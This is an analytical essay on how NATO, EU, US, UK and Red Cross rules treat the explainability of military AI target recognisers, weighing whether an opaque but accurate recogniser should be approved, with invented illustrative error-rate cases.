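NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and mentions verification and validation. The principle is closer to the American idea of traceability than to a requirement to explain what a network has learned, and it does not specify who should be able to understand the application.

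In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board started work on a certification standard to turn the principles into practical checks, aiming to finish it by the end of that year. Such a standard would have to specify who must understand a recogniser and what that understanding must enable them to do. The principle leaves both out, and an assessor can't certify that a recogniser is "appropriately understandable" without knowing both.

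The UK Ministry of Defence argues that responsible AI processes increase assurance between NATO members, and it wants members to share an approach. For example, if a British aircraft receives target labels from another member's recogniser, its crew may know nothing about the recogniser's training data. With a shared standard, the crew could at least find out which conditions the other country had tested.

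The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so a company that also sells its military ship recogniser to a civilian coastguard cannot claim the exclusion for that sale. The act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI gives defence ministries technical advice but creates no legal duty.

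### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 gives the Pentagon's General Counsel a role in reviewing autonomous weapons.

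The article doesn't require anyone to explain how a weapon works, but reviewers have to predict what it will do. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, so a reviewer of a learned recogniser needs to know how often it confuses civilian vehicles with military ones and where it would operate. The article also doesn't specify who conducts the review or how, and states don't have to publish the results.

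The location matters as much as the error rate. Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of tanks and wrongly labels 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks:

| Area | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks labelled "tank" | Civilian vehicles labelled "tank" | Civilian share of all "tanks" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front line | 100 | 10 | 95 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Town | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

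Nearly every vehicle that the recogniser labels a tank at the front line is a tank, but about half of those it labels tanks in the town are civilian vehicles. A reviewer might approve the weapon for open battlefields but forbid its use near towns unless a person makes a further check. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows this kind of distinction.

Learned features matter here because the 1% rate was measured in a test. If the network partly relies on bare soil to recognise civilian vehicles, the rate could be much higher on asphalt, and the figure of 51% would be too low. A reviewer who knew about this reliance could ask for tests on asphalt. Without that knowledge, the reviewer would need test images from every kind of place where the weapon might be used, and would have to restrict its use in places the images didn't cover. The British policy requires project teams to seek legal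 advice at the beginning, when collecting more images is still fairly cheap.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants states to adopt new binding rules. In May 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on the rest, including what types of target they can attack and where and for how long they can operate.

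This is the most demanding wording on explanation in any of these texts, because a weapon that people could predict but not explain would fail it. The more natural reading is that someone should be able to give the reason for an effect, such as why the weapon struck a bus. If a thorough chart of a recogniser's errors counted as an explanation, "explained" would add nothing to "predicted", because people already need such a chart to predict the effects. The recommendation concerns the weapon's effects, not the network's internal features, so "The network mistook the bus's roof rack for a gun" might be sufficient if an investigator could establish it. "Sufficiently" has no agreed threshold, and the recommendation has no legal force unless states adopt it.

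States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which cover human responsibility and the review of new weapons but do not mention explanation or predictability. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of states and nongovernmental organisations want international regulation or a ban. The UN had set 2026 as its target for a binding treaty, but in 2025 negotiators were still discussing draft text, including definitions.

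Just Security attributes the lack of progress largely to disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The definition would also limit which systems any clause on explanation applied to. If it included only weapons that attack without human approval, the treaty would not cover a recogniser that recommends targets to an operator, even if the recogniser was opaque and the operator rarely disagreed with it.

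| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | When | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | "Relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources | Design | Binds the Pentagon; NSPM-11 ordered an update |
| US Senate defence bill (June 2026 draft) | Controllers; nobody named for the records | Monitoring data; records of target selection data and logic | Operation and afterwards | None unless enacted |
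| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Each group that deals with the AI | The system and its outputs, as far as the group's role requires | Whole life of the system | Binds the ministry's staff, but allows tailoring |
| NATO principle (2021) | Nobody named | AI applications in general | Not stated | Political commitment |
| Article 36 (1977) | The reviewing state | Whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use | Study, development, acquisition or adoption | Binds parties to the protocol |
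| Red Cross recommendation (2021) | Nobody named | The weapon's effects | Design and use | None unless states adopt it |

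## Whether an unexplained system should be approved

The rules on explanation leave open whether an authority should approve a recogniser that does well in tests but that nobody can explain. The argument against approval has five premises:

1. An authority should approve a system only if it has good reason to be confident that the system will work, within stated limits, where the armed forces will use it.
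2. Tests justify that confidence only for the conditions they represent.
3. War produces conditions that the tests do not represent.
4. For those conditions, confidence requires knowing which features decide the output.
5. Present techniques do not reliably supply that knowledge.

The argument's conclusion is that the authority should refuse approval or limit it to bounded uses. The premises mainly support limiting it, because they give no reason to doubt the system in conditions that the tests represent. They support refusal only if no useful mission stays within those conditions or nobody can keep the system within them.

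### What refusal would cost

Premise 1 leaves out the alternative. If an authority refuses a recogniser, people or older software must do the work, and they make mistakes too. Suppose tired analysts mislabel 5% of civilian vehicles as military, and an unexplained recogniser mislabels 1% in tests. Even if its error rate tripled to 3% in the field, refusing it would put more civilians at risk. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, similarly compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law of war.

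The comparison is fair, but it needs the error rate in the field, which might be ten times the test rate rather than three times. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves the outcome or saves effort.

They also describe when using an opaque system might be justified. They treat judgement as a limited resource, because a person can make only so many good decisions before tiring. A commander who expects an attack on several fronts may run out of it. If no simpler system or colleague can relieve her, she might let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and keep the decisions about other targets for herself.

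### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think a good record makes explanation unnecessary. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the view that a model's reliability rests entirely on its track record, so its opacity has no bearing on whether people should believe its outputs. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends a related position, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person may believe an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that, on this view, nobody has to understand an algorithm's inner workings to establish that it is reliable. The evidence comes from outside the algorithm, from its measured performance, the methods behind it and the competence of the people who build and use it, and people trust microscopes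 on similar grounds.

However, Durán does not think a high score is enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the first network had probably learned a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that no one should believe its classifications, because facial traits alone give no reason to think that someone is a criminal.

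The network that Shaya trained on MSTAR backgrounds is in the same position. It was right far more often than chance, but nobody has a reason to expect that it could identify a tank from the surrounding grass anywhere else. Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. Premise 2 therefore still holds, because even a reliabilist needs a reason to expect a similar score in new conditions.

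### Conditions that nobody tested

Every weapon meets conditions that nobody tested. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, writes that even a program with fixed rules will do things its operators did not foresee, because they do not know what it will encounter. He discusses Arthur Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can list the drone's movements in advance, but people may still be able to predict how it will react to a given obstacle. For Wood, predicting these reactions is what matters. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, write that the law does not require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had.

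But engineers can predict how an artillery shell will behave in conditions they haven't tested, because physics describes how wind and distance affect its path. If they have fired it at 10 and 20 kilometres, they can calculate what it will do at 15. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that modern machine-learning models typically have no formal theory that guarantees their behaviour. This makes it harder to predict how they will perform in untested conditions. The accuracy of Shaya's networks, for example, varied widely even when the radar's viewing angle changed by the same amount.

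*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) recommends testing systems under changed conditions and with inputs crafted to confuse them. This more varied testing would help, but an enemy can keep looking for conditions that the testers missed.

Premise 3 matters more for some tasks than for others. Wood's example is an AI pilot for dogfights between jet fighters, which is opaque but has little opportunity to attack the wrong kind of target. Kwik and Van Engers describe air and sea as much less cluttered than land, and report that Israel used its Guardium ground vehicle autonomously only along the well-mapped border with Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one type of military AI may not apply to another. An authority could reasonably accept an opaque system for intercepting missiles at sea and reject one for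 finding tanks near a town.

### Dogs, soldiers and copies of a network

Wood's main disagreement is with premise 4. He thinks training can teach soldiers when a weapon will work and when it won't, even if it doesn't explain why. Soldiers already work with people and animals whose minds they cannot inspect.

A combat dog's handler knows from experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general but would probably be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood says his dog, Buddy, has at least six recognisable ways of sniffing, one of which means that he has detected food and needs to go on the leash. Telling a stranger that this sniffing is "faster and more frantic" would not help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

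In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) uses the comparison to propose that the people who will use an opaque system should be its handlers, taking part in its training, trying to trick it, and staying involved when technicians repair it.

This is good advice, but the comparison has limits. A handler can learn to read a dog's signs of fear or distraction, but a recogniser may output only a label and a confidence score, and the score can be high when the label is wrong. Wood also recognises that networked systems can spread one mistake across many weapons. Suppose a new camouflage pattern has a 1% chance of fooling any one soldier or any one network. It will fool about one of 100 soldiers who judge independently. If 100 drones carry the same network, the average number of errors is the same, but there is a 1% chance that the pattern fools all 100 at once.

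Wood's handlers also need more knowledge than the dog comparison suggests. They have to know what data the system learned from, what mistakes it made in training, and what makes it respond as it does. Wood and Rebera come close to premise 4 when they say that someone who lacks a minimal understanding of a system's likely mistakes should not deploy it.

The premise is still too strong, because people can sometimes predict failures without knowing the features that cause them. For example, they may have often seen the system fail in snow. But those failures don't show how it will perform on asphalt. Someone who knows that the network relies on the ground has a reason to test it on asphalt before a mission there.

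### Partial knowledge and narrow limits

Premise 5 is also too strong. Engineers cannot list everything a network relies on, but they can often check whether it relies on a feature they suspect, for example by replacing the grass behind a tank. Such a check is a test, so testing and explaining overlap more than the argument assumes. The remaining danger is that the network relies on a feature nobody suspected.

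Limiting how a system is used can make up for some of what is not known about how it works. Wood and Rebera suggest restricting where and for how long an opaque system operates, and giving it cautious decision rules. Keeping a weapon away from people makes its mistakes less harmful, whatever causes them. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) reports a view that keeping autonomous weapons to rural, unpopulated areas would ease some worries about civilians.

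The right limit for making mistakes rare depends on what causes them. An authority that doesn't know a recogniser relies on grass has no particular reason to restrict the terrain where it is used. Runtime monitoring has the same weakness, because ordinary monitoring code can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to set.

### Wood's doubts about explanations in the field

Wood doubts that reliable explanations of networks would help much during a mission, even if researchers solved the problem in premise 5 and could produce them. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read its explanations. A list prepared beforehand would either be too long to use or leave out something the weapon later encountered.

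Explanations can also mislead a person who can intervene. Wood uses an example from Rudin, in which a heat map showing why a picture of a dog might be a Siberian husky looks much like one showing why it might be a flute. A fuller explanation could take too long to read in combat. Commanders might also assume that anyone can operate an explainable system, and train operators less thoroughly on its weaknesses. Wood worries that explainability could become a "check box" for permission to deploy.

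Wood thinks that how well people and machines work together matters more than whether the software can be explained, and cites Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, not to opaque software.

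The user experiments in which explanations raised confidence but not accuracy support his warning. But an authority decides on approval before a mission, when designers and testers still have time to use explanations. Wood agrees that explanations are almost certain to benefit designers. If an explanation helps testers find that a recogniser fails on asphalt, they can tell the operator not to use it there, and the operator never has to interpret a heat map.

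### The law's demand for foresight

Kwik and Van Engers find no explicit ban on opaque AI in the law of armed conflict, but argue that several duties depend on foresight. A commander must direct attacks at military targets, take feasible precautions, and compare the expected harm to civilians with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who cannot foresee how a weapon will respond to a crowd or an enemy's countermeasures cannot carry out these duties properly. They conclude that a state that gave up all interpretability for performance would not comply with the law.

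Kwik and Van Engers suggest that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough for commanders, whom they do not expect to study an algorithm when lives are at stake. They want most of the work done during development, so that reviewers can approve a weapon conditionally and attach instructions. In the Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses during design, so operators did not know about them. Kwik and Van Engers's view of what operators need is therefore close to Wood's.

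The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), by Scott Sullivan of West Point, argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to recommend it and how the system weighed that information. Not knowing this is a serious problem if the recommendation is the only evidence. But if a drone's camera also shows a tank, the commander can verify the target without knowing why the radar network chose it.

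Making a system explainable may also reduce its performance. The Asser Institute (2024) describes this as a dilemma, since lower performance means more errors, while lower explainability makes it harder to hold users to account. *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), a later chapter by the two Amsterdam scholars, argues that the law sets a minimum for each and that performance should take priority once a system meets both. The guidelines are qualitative, so someone still has to decide what the minimums are for a particular weapon. Sullivan doubts that opaque models always perform better, and the physics-based radar networks that matched ordinary ones on MSTAR give that doubt some support.

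### Who answers for a mistake

The argument from accountability is separate, and would apply even to a very reliable system. Any weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target. Someone must then find the cause and determine who was at fault, and both are harder when no one can explain how the system works.

States have a duty to stop violations from recurring and to prosecute the most serious ones. Kwik and Van Engers explain that a prosecutor usually has to show that a person intended the result or at least knew of the risk. They discuss *US v. Coscia*, an American case in which a trader used an algorithm to manipulate a market. The court found intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for this function. If the algorithm had learned to manipulate the market by itself while maximising profit, there would have been no such request. Opacity could therefore protect people who avoid finding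 out what their system does.

Wood holds the handler responsible, just as a dog's handler is responsible when the dog bites the wrong person. Salmanowitz would hold responsible whoever delegated the task, and that person would ideally have reviewed the system's explanations in simulation first. Marijan cites Ananny and Crawford, who recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of only the model. The Vincennes case supports this recommendation, since an investigator who examined only the software would have missed most of what went wrong.

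Naming a handler settles who must answer for a mistake, but it is unfair to blame someone for a weakness nobody could have known about. Good records can help show which risks were foreseeable. If the approval document states that nobody has tested a recogniser on asphalt and a commander uses it there anyway, an investigator can show, without explaining the network, that the commander could have foreseen the risk. If the commander uses the recogniser within its approved limits and it causes a strike on a bus, the commander may be blameless, and the investigator should question the people who set the limits.

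The duty to prevent an error from recurring is harder to meet. According to Kwik and Van Engers, users who cannot correct the cause of an error must withdraw the weapon. If the network is unexplained, a military could have to withdraw every copy after one serious error. This risk is mainly a reason to approve such systems on condition that developers store the systems' inputs and list the conditions they have not tested. It becomes a reason to refuse approval if the weapon would leave too little evidence for any investigation.

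### Three illustrative cases

The following cases and their numbers are invented.

Recogniser A is right 99% of the time in tests, but nobody can explain it. Recogniser B is right 92% of the time and gives reasons that people can check. In tested conditions, A makes 10 errors per 1,000 vehicles and B makes 80. Analysts would have to catch seven out of eight of B's errors to match A, which the user experiments suggest is unlikely.

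Now suppose A relies on the background and falls to 40% in unfamiliar scenes. B's engineers used its explanations to find and remove the same fault, so B falls only to 85%.

| Share of vehicles in unfamiliar scenes | A's errors per 1,000 | B's errors per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 80 |
| 10% | 69 | 87 |
| 20% | 128 | 94 |

B does better once more than about 13% of the vehicles are in unfamiliar scenes. If both systems meet the legal minimums, the authority should prefer A for a mission that stays within tested conditions and B for one that often leaves them. People who favor performance have to accept that the 99% was measured in the test, not on the mission. B's advantage comes from its 85%, which someone must measure in new scenes, so those who favor explanation still have to rely on testing. The same testing would reveal A's weakness without any explanation, if the testers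 knew which scenes to try.

Engineers may know that a recogniser takes a shortcut by relying partly on the ground, and the authority may consider approving it for only one stretch of desert. Approving it would be consistent with the argument against unexplained systems if the tests cover the desert's actual variation, including after rain, when wet sand reflects radar differently.

Whether to approve the recogniser depends largely on how it uses the ground. If it learned that tanks stand on gravel and trucks on sand, an enemy can defeat it by parking a tank on sand inside the approved area. Engineers should therefore test every type of vehicle on every kind of ground in that desert. The authority can approve the recogniser despite the shortcut if accuracy holds up, but should refuse if it labels tanks on sand as trucks. Supporters of narrow limits have to accept that conditions can change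 even within one place. Still, a network should not be rejected just because it has a shortcut, since engineers can test for a known shortcut, which can make it less dangerous than an unknown one.

A recogniser may correctly label a T-72 but output an incorrect explanation. Suppose the explanation cites the long gun. When an engineer removes the gun from the image, the score does not change, and further tests show that the network used the turret.

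Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability (whether a model's predictions match the world) from faithfulness (whether an explanation matches the model). They accept that reliability is enough when people only need the prediction. Any support the tests give the label therefore still stands, and someone who judges a system by its performance can keep using the label in tested conditions.

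The false reason still matters, partly because an operator may not notice that it is false. The tank does have a long gun, so an operator who checks will find one. The gun is good evidence that the recogniser is right about this tank, but not that it will be right about the next one. If the authority had approved the recogniser for new terrain because guns look much the same everywhere, it would have to withdraw that part of the approval until someone tested the recogniser there.

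Correcting the stated reason to "turret" would not be enough to restore the approval. Oh and Jin argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not show that the model reflects how the world works. The network might be using a turret echo that only the T-72 had in the training images but that many other vehicles share, so even a true explanation needs checking against other vehicles. A false explanation can be worse than none, so if the recogniser often gives false reasons, its developer should remove them from the operator's display.
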